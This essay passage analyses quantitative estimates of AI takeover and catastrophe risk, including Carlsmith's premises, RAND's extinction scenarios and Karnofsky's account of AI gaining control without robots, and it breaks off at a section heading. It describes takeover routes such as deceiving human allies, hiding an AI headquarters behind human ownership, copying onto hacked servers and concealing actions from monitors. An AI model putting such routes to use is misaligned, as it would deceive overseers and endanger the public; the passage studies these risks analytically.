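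AI systems are now roughly as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project that uses them to predict AI disasters of different sizes, from a thousand deaths up to a tenth of the world's population. The AI systems put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. One advantage of the project is that smaller disasters can be counted as they happen. If they are more or less frequent than predicted, that is some evidence about the larger ones, but it may be weak evidence because a disaster that kills a thousand people may have very different causes from one that kills a billion.

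Critics doubt that any of this makes the largest estimates reliable. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that the numbers don't come from a validated model or method, so they are only as credible as the reasons people give for them. It doesn't reject forecasting in general, and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote it, advises the LEAP panel. The criticism applies even more strongly to any attempt to use these figures to estimate how much of the risk rests on autonomous physical takeover, since nobody has forecast that share directly.

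Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. People's conditional forecasts are hard to check because they can be scored only if their conditions come true. AI progress to 2030 can't be both slow and rapid, so at least one column of the panel's catastrophe forecasts will never be tested.

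## Models that multiply out the steps to catastrophe

Panel forecasts rarely show which causal steps the forecasters had in mind. Some researchers instead write out a route to catastrophe as a series of premises, give each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiply. The inputs are still guesses, so the result is no more certain than a panel's. But a critic can identify a premise that seems wrong and see how changing its probability changes the total, which rises or falls in proportion.

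### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known model of this kind comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considers only what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It also makes and carries out plans using a model of the world good enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve.

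| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Carlsmith's probability | Forms of the embodiment objection that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | Competence |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | None directly |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Motive |
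| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Motive, competence |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | Physical action, competence |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the individual premises. He had already warned that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and that plausible low and high inputs gave results from 1% to 40%.

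Carlsmith's 5% estimate covers only takeover risk. It excludes cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people, and cases in which misaligned AI does existential harm without seeking power. So it can't show what share of all AI risk comes from takeover.

### Which premise each form attacks

The competence form applies most directly to premise 1, but an APS system needs to excel only at some powerful tasks. Showing that software lacks common sense is no reason to lower the 65% unless hacking, research and persuasion all depend on common sense. The later premises also assume premise 1 is true, so someone who has already lowered its probability because AI lacks a certain skill shouldn't lower the probability of premise 5 for the same reason. They could still do so if a takeover requires the skill but an APS system doesn't.

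Jaeger argues that an algorithm's goals always come from outside. This doesn't affect premise 1, because Carlsmith counts a system as a planner if treating it as one predicts its behaviour, and he allows for systems that have a goal only after someone gives them a task. To lower Carlsmith's overall estimate, the motive form has to show that such systems wouldn't seek power even when power would help with the task, which would weaken premises 3 and 4.

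Carlsmith supports those premises with instrumental convergence, the same idea that MIRI used against the motive form, and with some experimental evidence. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek among movable blocks and ramps, rewarding them only for staying hidden or for spotting the other team. The hiders learned to lock blocks in place to keep the seekers out of their room, and then to take the ramps in with them before the seekers could use them. Both teams learned to control resources, though neither was rewarded for doing so. This is weak evidence about APS systems because the setting was simple, the agents may not have been planning in any strong sense, and the experimenters weren't trying to discourage the behaviour.

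A related objection is that people want power because natural selection favoured those who did, and that AI has no such history. Carlsmith replies that some versions of this objection don't account for instrumental convergence. He takes more seriously the possibility that developers could train power-seeking out of a system, since they would be trying to and evolution was not. That would make premise 3 less likely, for a reason unrelated to whether AI systems have bodies.

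The physical-action form mainly affects premise 5. It has little effect on premise 4, because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, could come from disrupted finance and infrastructure. For premise 5, Carlsmith lists 11 factors that would affect whether a system could gain power, including secrecy, money, hacking, automated infrastructure and human labour. He thinks general-purpose robots and flexible automated factories would be especially useful to it. But like MIRI, he thinks a system could get people to work for it, and he thinks its main route to power might be peaceful, such as selling valuable goods and services. He also notes that some research needs laboratories and physical experiments, which take time and are hard to hide. He doesn't divide the 40% among these factors, so his model doesn't show how much of it depends on robots.

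The motive form might even raise the probability of premise 6 slightly. One reason to doubt that disempowerment would be a catastrophe is that conscious, flourishing AI systems might create a good future of their own. Anyone who thinks nothing can matter to software would reject that reason. But the probability is already 95%, so raising it to 100% would add only about 0.3 percentage points to the total.

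### How other people filled in the premises

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), which rebuilds Carlsmith's argument as interactive software, gives the reviewers' median as 9.15%. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* lists 77% for one reviewer, Nate Soares of MIRI, while the answers of another, the philosopher David Thorstad, multiply to about 0.00002%.

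Thorstad didn't doubt that the technology was feasible, and he gave premise 1 a higher probability (75%) than Carlsmith did. He gave 0.1% to premise 3 and 0.5% to premise 5, and wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence. His doubts therefore partly overlap with those raised by the motive form, although he didn't need an argument about embodiment.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to a group of superforecasters. They answered alone at first, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform and updated their forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith reports their medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023):

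| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, whose probabilities multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him, but much more optimistic about what would happen after deployment. Their low total is therefore poor support for the competence form, at least as an objection to premise 1. Their median of 5% for disempowerment could equally reflect doubts about AI's physical reach or confidence that people would notice and stop a dangerous system.

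They also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, half their figure for APS systems. Carlsmith wonders whether the different definitions justify so large a gap. If they do, an argument that AI won't match people in general is weak evidence about whether it will be able to do the few things that premise 1 requires.

Premise 6 is partly a question of values, which is one reason Carlsmith gives for not deferring to the superforecasters. If permanent disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe by definition, both figures for premise 6 become 100%. The product of the superforecasters' medians then rises from about 0.2% to 0.5%, and Carlsmith's product barely changes.

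### Loss of control and everything else

Carlsmith's chain covers a single pathway. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, tries to cover all of them. It assumes that someone builds AGI by 2070 and defines AGI as AI that can do every economically valuable cognitive task as well as a human professional. The definition excludes manual work, so the model doesn't assume capable robots.

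The calculation has four steps:

1. *Total risk.* The modellers combined two Metaculus forecasts into a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. They divided this by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070, which gave 26%.
2. *Scenarios.* They sorted the catastrophes by whether competition is intense or mild, whether AI improves quickly or slowly, whether one system or several dominate, and whether AI is aligned with its operators. This makes 16 scenarios. For example, intense competition (60%), fast improvement (50%), a single dominant system (60%) and misalignment (70%) multiply to 12.6% of all catastrophes.
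3. *Cause.* They estimated how much of each scenario's risk comes from loss of control. The answers ranged from 1%, for a single aligned system that develops slowly under mild competition, to 70%, for several misaligned systems that develop fast under intense competition. The weighted average was 35%, which leaves 65% for everything else.
4. *Recoverability.* They estimated how often humanity would fail to recover. The averages work out at about 63% for loss of control and 35% for everything else.

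Multiplying these gives the final figures. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Outcome | Loss of control | Everything else | Total | Loss of control's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% | 49% |
| Recoverable | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% | 23% |
| All catastrophes | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% | 35% |

Loss of control causes about a third of the catastrophes but half of the unrecoverable ones. Accepting an objection that rules it out would therefore reduce an estimate of existential risk by a larger proportion than an estimate of all catastrophes.

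This result follows from step 4. If both kinds of catastrophe were equally hard to recover from, loss of control would account for 35% of catastrophes at every level of severity. The modellers assumed that catastrophes without loss of control would be easier to recover from, because they expected AI under human control to have some safeguards that limit the damage. They set the chance of not recovering from these catastrophes between 20% and 55%, depending on the scenario. Using 20% throughout would raise loss of control's share of unrecoverable catastrophes to 63%, and using 55% would lower it to 38%, still above the 35% expected if both kinds were equally hard to recover from.

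The modellers chose 20% as the minimum because they thought AI-assisted pandemics and nuclear wars could be devastating even with AI under control. For instance, an attacker might release several pathogens at once, against crops as well as people. A commenter on the post replied that early detection, quarantine and rapid vaccine production would help against these pandemics too. If so, recovery is more likely than the modellers assumed, and loss of control accounts for more than half of the unrecoverable catastrophes.

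### What the 26% covers

The starting figure affects the size of each risk but not its share of the total. Metaculus users have since lowered the forecasts behind that figure, so the same calculation would now give smaller risks. Dividing by 65% assumes that AI causes no such catastrophe unless AGI is developed by 2070.

A more serious problem is that the AI "failure-mode" in the Metaculus question may not include misuse, but the modellers assigned 65% of the total to categories such as misuse. If the forecasters left misuse out, its risk should be added to the 26% rather than counted within it, and loss of control would make up a larger share of the original 26%.

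The Metaculus questions also concern events that kill at least a tenth of humanity. The modellers' list of outcomes without loss of control includes stable totalitarianism and a future with permanently poor values, neither of which has to kill anyone. Properly including outcomes that kill no one would raise the total. It could raise either the share with loss of control or the share without it, because AI systems might also disempower people without killing them.

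The modellers' estimate of 11.7% assumes AGI by 2070. They also derive a figure of about 12% from Metaculus alone, but without that assumption, so the comparable estimate from their own model is about 7.6%. They take some comfort from the similarity between 11.7% and 12%, but even a real match would have been weak confirmation because both calculations start from the same forecasts.

Loss of control is also broader here than takeover, since it includes automated companies that drift out of human control and military systems that accidentally escalate a conflict. The modellers put the risk from misaligned, power-seeking AI, the subject of Carlsmith's report, at less than 5%, so takeover makes up less than 43% of their estimate of existential risk. But they count mixed cases as loss of control, such as a power-seeking system that spreads confusion until people start a nuclear war. The motive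 form would remove the AI system's part there, but people might have started the war anyway.

### Adding up separate futures

Another method is to list possible futures, give each a probability and add up the bad ones. AI Impacts reproduces a list by the forecaster Peter Wildeford in which AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 in 25.2% of futures:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| An unaligned AI system takes control of the world | 13% |
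| An unaligned AI system causes human extinction | 1% |
| A group of people takes over the world using AI | 4% |
| A group of people does so and causes human extinction | 0.2% |
| AI broadly shares human values, but people abuse animals or digital minds on an existential scale | 7% |

Unaligned AI accounts for 14 of the 25.2 percentage points (56%), but for 1 of the 1.2 points that involve extinction (83%). These figures follow the same pattern as the scenario model. They are one person's guesses, which he has since revised, but he reached them by a different method. The forecasts in the previous section show this pattern too, because forecasters thought AI catastrophes were more likely than biological ones to kill nearly everyone.

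Takeover's share therefore probably rises with the severity threshold, although nobody has measured by how much. In Wildeford's list, 13 of the 14 percentage points for unaligned AI are for outcomes short of extinction, so nearly all of his takeover estimate would remain even if AI couldn't hunt down the last survivors.

Some published estimates can't be divided up like this. AI Impacts also lists a 2019 estimate by Paul Christiano that failure to align AI would make the future 10% worse in expectation. That could mean a 10% chance of losing all of the future's value or a 20% chance of losing half of it. The estimate covers only alignment failures, and it doesn't give the probability of a takeover or its share of the total risk.

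### A model of cyber misuse

Researchers can model misuse in steps too, often with better data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. Each model calculates an expected annual loss in dollars from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.

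The team first used case studies and intelligence about real attackers to estimate each loss when attackers made little or no use of AI. It then estimated how the inputs would change if the attackers' AI systems reached given scores on two tests of hacking skill. Nine cybersecurity experts made these second estimates for one of the risk models. For wider coverage, the team used language models to simulate expert estimates, and a human specialist checked the results for implausible values. The simulated experts often predicted less extra harm from AI than the human experts did.

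The AI systems of the time raised the expected loss in seven of the nine models. The loss was significantly higher still for systems that could reliably complete every task in the two tests. AI increased both the quantity and the quality of attacks, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, so the direction of these findings is more useful than their size.

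As with other misuse, only the competence form of the embodiment objection applies here. It could justify a lower estimate of an attacker's chance of success, but a critic would have to explain why skills that AI systems already show in tests wouldn't carry over to real attacks.

These losses can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5%. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could come from thousands of small thefts or from a 1% annual chance of a $100 billion disaster. Only the second would make a catastrophe likely within a lifetime. To compare misuse with takeover, a modeller would need the probability of the largest losses, not the average loss.

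### Whether chains understate the risk

Critics of Carlsmith's method say that splitting a claim into many premises makes it look less likely than it is, an error they call the multiple-stage fallacy. When people judge a later premise, they may forget to assume that the earlier ones are true. They may also hesitate to assign any premise a probability as high as 99%, so each extra premise lowers the final estimate. The conclusion may also come true by a route that skips a premise.

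Carlsmith accepts that these biases are possible. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit his premises. He also tried a version with only three premises, which again gave about 5%, but this was a weak test because he already knew the answer from the longer version. In the forum discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he argued that not breaking a claim into steps can hide how many things have to happen for it to be true.

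Better evidence comes from people who estimated the total both ways. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist writing as Froolow, includes a survey of 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Their direct estimates of the chance that AGI, if built, would get out of control and cause a catastrophe averaged 23%, while multiplying their average answers to the separate premises gave 19%. For the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39% and 30%. The gap was proportionally much larger among the superforecasters, with a direct estimate of 1% and a product of 0.2%, although multiplying a group's medians can itself distort the result. Multiplying the steps does seem to give lower numbers, but the difference varies too much for a standard correction.

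The survey also included a premise that Carlsmith's chain lacks, that nobody would deliberately give AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity. Respondents gave this a 62.5% chance on average, which leaves a 37.5% chance that someone would. Froolow added the premise to separate misuse from loss of control. The chain therefore excludes a large misuse branch, which an estimate of total AI risk would have to include.

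Froolow's main argument is that chains overstate the risk when people ignore how uncertain each premise is. Froolow's best estimate is 1.6%, with the true risk more likely than not below 3%. As an invented example, suppose a catastrophe needs two things to happen, and each has either a 90% or a 10% chance, with both values equally plausible. The product is then 81%, 9%, 9% or 1%. The middle value is 9%, well below the 25% from multiplying the two averages.

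But the average of the four products is still 25%, and the average is the relevant figure for someone deciding how much to worry. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* makes this reply using Carlsmith's model. As the uncertainty about his premises grows, the median falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes. For the same reason, a curve fitted to his reviewers' answers has a median below 1%, even though the median of their actual answers is 9.15%. Someone unsure whether AI needs a body should likewise average over both possibilities instead of adopting whichever seems more likely.

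The effect reverses if the chain describes survival. Soares has argued that avoiding catastrophe requires many separate things to go right. If so, uncertainty about each requirement makes survival look less likely. This framing suits a world in which many developers build dangerous systems and any one of them could cause the disaster, but it suits a world with many ways to correct mistakes much less well. People have got through earlier dangers without a complete plan, so a list of everything that must go right can overstate the risk by leaving out improvised solutions.

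A list of separate routes to disaster can also overstate the risk by counting the same catastrophe more than once. Wildeford's list mostly avoids this because its entries are alternative futures whose probabilities add up to about 100%. The scenario model avoids it by setting the total before dividing it. Adding a route to either one means lowering the probability of something already listed.

Carlsmith's 5% estimate leaves a 95% chance that no such disaster happens by 2070, which one commenter in the *Draft report* discussion thought was far too high. About half of that 95% comes from the chance that APS systems won't be feasible by then or that people won't have strong reasons to build them. If the systems are feasible and people do have strong reasons to build them, Carlsmith's figures put the risk at about 10%.

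## Scenario studies of the steps that need physical work

Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment covers robots, hired people, hacked infrastructure and peaceful trade. Scenario studies separate these by writing out what would have to happen. When a scenario requires physical work, the AI could use robots, existing machines under software control, people it pays or deceives, or people who knowingly take its side. The physical-action form of the embodiment objection applies only to steps that none of the last three could do.

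### RAND's three routes to extinction

RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tried to disprove it by examining three scenarios, which were nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse that left survivors.

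The table lists RAND's conclusions alongside the physical work involved in each scenario. The third column is an inference from the scenarios, not part of RAND's findings.

| Scenario | Physical work | Who could do it without new robots | RAND's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Launching the weapons | Armed forces and their existing systems | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Laboratory work, release, reaching isolated survivors | People, except perhaps at the end | Can't rule it out |
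| Geoengineering | Making greenhouse gases on an industrial scale | Chemical plants and their staff | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes three versions of the nuclear scenario. A government might give AI a part in decisions about nuclear weapons, an AI system might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might gain unauthorised control. None of these requires a robot, and RAND expected AI in the third case to work through computer connections rather than physical ones.

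Vermeer's team rejected nuclear weapons as a route to human extinction because some people would survive. Even if all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads went off, they could not irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether an AI can do physical work, so the objection that an AI has no body removes little of the nuclear risk. That risk could be large if catastrophe is defined as the death of a tenth of humanity.

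Robots matter more in the pathogen scenario, but mainly at the end. According to Scientific American, a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a pandemic could plausibly cause extinction, but only if AI also reached the communities that had cut themselves off. This matches what the 2022 forecasting teams thought about isolated survivors. The RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, states that AI would need "the assistance of humans or the availability of generally capable robotics". Human helpers could do the early work, but they would be much harder to find once the pandemic was killing them too.

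Geoengineering involves by far the most material, yet it may depend least on robots. It would take a few hundred megatons of gases much more potent than carbon dioxide, less than the mass of plastic made each year. Industry can already produce such gases at scale, so an AI system would mostly have to organise the work and hide its purpose from international monitors. RAND's researchers considered this a possible disproof of their hypothesis, but they couldn't say how AI would be instrumental. People might be able to do this without AI, and if so, only part of the risk belongs in an estimate of AI risk.

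### Four requirements

From these cases, Vermeer's team derived four things that an AI system would need to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

The team concluded that an attempt would fail if any of these requirements was missing. Each form of the embodiment objection implies that at least one would be. The motive form implies that an AI system would lack the objective. The competence form may imply that it couldn't persuade people, if understanding them takes bodily experience. The physical-action form could be used against the second requirement, but it is much stronger against the fourth, because people can give an AI system access to existing machines but can't maintain its power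 supply after they are dead.

If RAND is right, a reader who fully accepts any one of these denials could rule out nearly all of the risk that AI causes extinction on its own initiative. But the RAND report says that extinction is implausible unless "an actor" intends it, and the actor could be a person. Denying that AI would have a motive would therefore not reduce the risk of extinction through misuse.

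Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes stopping AI development because people care about its benefits and the risk is highly uncertain. But he supports researching AI safety, reducing the number of nuclear weapons, limiting potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance.

Each of the three verdicts also covers only one method. RAND's researchers acknowledge that an attacker might combine methods, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to any later disaster. For both reasons, extinction is more likely than the separate verdicts suggest.

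### Control without extinction

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks, replies to RAND that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, which had 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's population. The Observatory argues that an AI could gain control in a similar way and cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. It also objects that RAND's pathogen scenario requires capable robots, when an AI could hire or persuade people instead.

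The complaint about robots seems partly mistaken, since the sentence in the RAND report allows for human assistance as an alternative to them. The Rotterdam example is also incomplete, because Germany had an army in the Netherlands to follow up the threat, whereas an AI system would have to obtain one. The example shows that taking control can require few deaths, but not that it can require little physical force. The Observatory's suggestion that AI might manipulate people into not resisting at all would avoid that problem, but the Observatory admits that this is speculative.

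One reader objected that the reply judged RAND's study by a different standard from the one it had set, because RAND had deliberately limited the study to extinction. That is a fair defence of the study, but it also means that RAND's doubts about extinction are not a reason to discount estimates that include permanent disempowerment, as most of the survey figures do.

### Starting without bodies

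In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky gave the best-known account of how AI could gain control without starting with robots. He assumes that AI systems with roughly human skills are working together to overthrow humanity, and considers what they could do if each were limited to work that a person can do remotely from a computer. He leaves their motives to other essays, so his argument does not answer the motive form.

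Much of the argument depends on how many copies could run. Karnofsky supposes that training the first such system, around 2036, takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used in training could run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough for several hundred million copies to work for a year each, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and do research to run more copies on each one.

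But several hundred million copies would still lack bodies, so Karnofsky argues that they would recruit people through deception, threats or genuine promises of better treatment later. These allies could rent servers and buy property for what he calls an "AI headquarters". It would legally belong to people, so the authorities might find the danger hard to detect or act on. Alternatively, AI systems might use a company's servers as their headquarters while appearing to do their assigned work.

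From there, the systems could build factories and military robots, infiltrate computer systems until they could disable other people's equipment, develop very powerful weapons, or combine these. On this account, the robots come late, after people have already provided the money, buildings and legal cover. Someone who accepts the physical-action form could rule out the robot army but would still have to explain why the other options would fail.

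Karnofsky also considers a scenario in which human-level AI is restricted to a small part of the world's computing power. A single system might then break into enough servers to copy itself, find a few allies and rent more computers through them. To an outsider, this could look like a group of people running a trading business. This version needs fewer people at first, but its later stages depend on the same kind of growth.

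Karnofsky compares the situation to a vast population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. The comparison is vivid, but it assumes that the attackers understand human beings, which may not hold under the competence form. He calls his detailed routes speculative. Their weakest point is probably the long period in which many helpers, companies and governments either don't notice what is happening or decide not to stop it, rather than the hiring of the first helper.

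*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions of "Robot Insurgency", a RAND exercise that tested how a government might respond late in such a scenario. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the exercise, the agents controlled drones, robots and the systems that run water and power supplies.

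The participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many said that current capabilities would not be enough, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if AI agents had already spread through many systems. The exercise assumed this spread, so it can't show how likely it is. It does suggest that attackers working through existing machines could gain time because nobody knows who they are.

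### Bodies as one channel among several

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reply to the objection that AI has no body. They treat a robotic body as one channel of influence, alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. An AI system's influence depends on which actions these channels permit and what safeguards constrain them. A body adds options, but the system can have serious physical effects without one.

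Sienicki and Sienicki offer modest evidence. They cite ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between written reasoning and actions in a test environment, and Toolformer, a model trained to decide when to call other programs and to use the results. Both show that a text model can act through software, but they point out that neither shows unrestricted autonomy or reliable operation of critical infrastructure.

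They also concede to the critics that intelligence alone does not make a system dangerous, because its practical power also depends on its autonomy, resources, authority and connections to other systems. The same model may be fairly harmless when it answers single questions and much less so when a company gives it tools, memory and permission to act. The physical-action objection is a reasonable complaint about arguments that go straight from intelligence to catastrophe and skip these conditions. But the people who deploy AI can supply most of the conditions without giving it a body.

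Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate the probability of extinction. They do give an identity that helps locate the effect of physical limits. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused through AI, and let Q be the chance that, after C, humanity avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The probability of an existential outcome is then

P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without C).

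Suppose, for illustration, that C has a 10% chance, Q is 70%, and gradual disempowerment without any such catastrophe has a 4% chance. The total is 3% + 4%, or 7%. If a critic shows that machines couldn't reach isolated survivors, Q might rise to 90%, and the total would fall to 5%. The 4% stays the same because gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on machines reaching survivors, so lowering it would require a different argument.

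### Who would keep the power on

The physical-action form of the argument is strongest when it concerns the AI system's own survival. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who co-founded MIRI, wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. An essay from AI Impacts replies that the AI would probably lose too in that case.

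AI runs on electricity from power plants that people operate, and the grid has many parts that break. The specialised chips in data centres last about five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few key companies at each stage. Engineers carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship. An AI system that killed the people who do this work would destroy its own supply of power and chips.

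The essay considers several ways out:

- The system might work out how to do everything itself. But it would be betting its future on skills it had never tried. Robots with perfect hands wouldn't solve this either, since most people have good hands and still couldn't make a chip.
- It might practise first. People would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.
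- It might force or persuade the skilled workers to cooperate. They are spread across many countries, so this is harder than winning over a small group chosen for the purpose.
- It might not care about surviving. In that case it presumably lacks long-term goals, and so has less reason to seize power to begin with. The essay accepts that a murder-suicide would remain possible.

A reader commented that the essay overstates the difficulties because it never tries to solve them from the AI's position. The reader agreed that a power-seeking AI would need people for some time, but thought the interesting question was how long, which the essay doesn't answer. The answer depends partly on what fails first. A stock of chips might last for years, but a power plant needs fuel and repairs much sooner.

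Even if the argument is completely right, it lowers the probability of extinction more than the probability of takeover. An AI system that needs engineers has a reason to keep them alive, and perhaps comfortable, but no reason to let them decide anything. Some of the probability of extinction would then shift to permanent disempowerment, so an estimate that counts both as existential catastrophe might hardly change.

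The argument also assumes that the damage stops when the AI stops. Sienicki and Sienicki note that one action in a sufficiently vulnerable system could start failures that continue without any AI directing them. A badly designed AI that doesn't plan for its own future, or a person who doesn't care what happens to the AI, could cause a catastrophe that way.

### How long robots might take

Advocates of the takeover scenario can accept the self-sufficiency argument but reply that it only describes the present, since an AI system with long-term goals could wait until robots were common. AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes roughly this. Its AI systems build a large robot economy with human approval before they release biological weapons in 2030, and drones then kill the last survivors.

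The length of the wait would depend on how quickly robots could multiply. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide the process into three stages in *The Industrial Explosion*, a Forethought research note they describe as rough. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots replace the workers in fully automated factories. Finally, very small machines build things at the scale of molecules.

*The Industrial Explosion* estimates that the human stage could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Output would double because workers become more productive, triple because organisations are better run, and double again because people move into manual work. Multiplied together, these give twelve, but the inputs are too uncertain for the difference to matter. Humans do nearly all the physical work in this stage, so AI might be able to get much more done physically before robots are common.

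For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots and the factories that make them could double in number about once a year with current physical technology. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, infers from standard data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Both estimates assume that AI can already do the cognitive work that people do, so they do not predict when this growth will begin.

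If a million capable robots doubled in number every year, there would be about a billion after ten years, equal to a fifth of the working-age population in Karnofsky's calculation. Starting with ten million would reach a billion a little over three years sooner. Running the power plants, mines and chip factories that AI depends on might take far fewer than a billion robots, though none of these estimates gives the number. The manufacturing limits that Denain and Rivière studied could slow growth in the early years.

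A delay of about ten years could remove much of the robot-dependent risk from an estimate that ends in 2030, but less from one that ends in 2100. Even in the longer estimate, the delay would still have some value, because people could use the time to learn how to control AI or to decide how much industry to hand over to it.

The spread of robots also weakens the claim that people would notice an AI system practising. If companies use AI to run factories and maintain power lines, it will acquire those skills openly and with their encouragement. It might not have to build its own machines either. RAND warns that a software update might be enough to let AI-enabled adversaries act physically through millions of robots, though it expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings and thinks established security practices could help.

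### Physical limits on human attackers

People who use AI to cause harm face the same kinds of physical limits that critics usually raise against takeover. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines what it would take for an AI-assisted attack to do $100 billion of damage. GovAI estimates that about 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week, which works out at about $140 per person per day. An outage of that size would cause about ten thousand times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a power grid.

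GovAI found no single technical obstacle that AI could remove to make a large cyberattack on the grid easy. The main constraint seems to be the ability to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. The attacker would need no robots, because the grid's own equipment would do the damage, but the grid's size and variety still protect it. An AI system attacking on its own initiative would face the same problem. If physical difficulty is a reason to lower the takeover estimate, it may also be a reason to lower the estimate for large cyberattacks by people.

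Leading states may already be able to carry out such an attack, but the threat of retaliation gives them strong reasons not to outside a war, so GovAI considers the effect of helping them unclear. AI that let unskilled people carry out the attack would probably create more serious dangers in other areas first. For these reasons, GovAI thinks the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for expensive safeguards designed specifically against it.

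The Delphi study originally used a threshold of $10 billion in damage. Attacks that do that much damage appear qualitatively easier, so physical limits would have lowered the study's estimate for cyberattacks much less under that threshold.

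## Trials and incidents where AI acted without a robot body

The claim that misuse, persuasion and hacking largely don't depend on robots has so far rested mostly on reasoning. Researchers have now tested parts of it on real people, and some evidence has emerged unplanned during tests of AI agents. No known trial or incident has come close to a catastrophe, even by the Delphi study's low threshold. The evidence concerns single steps along a pathway, and a step that works once in a small setting may fail in a large one.

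### Novices in a laboratory

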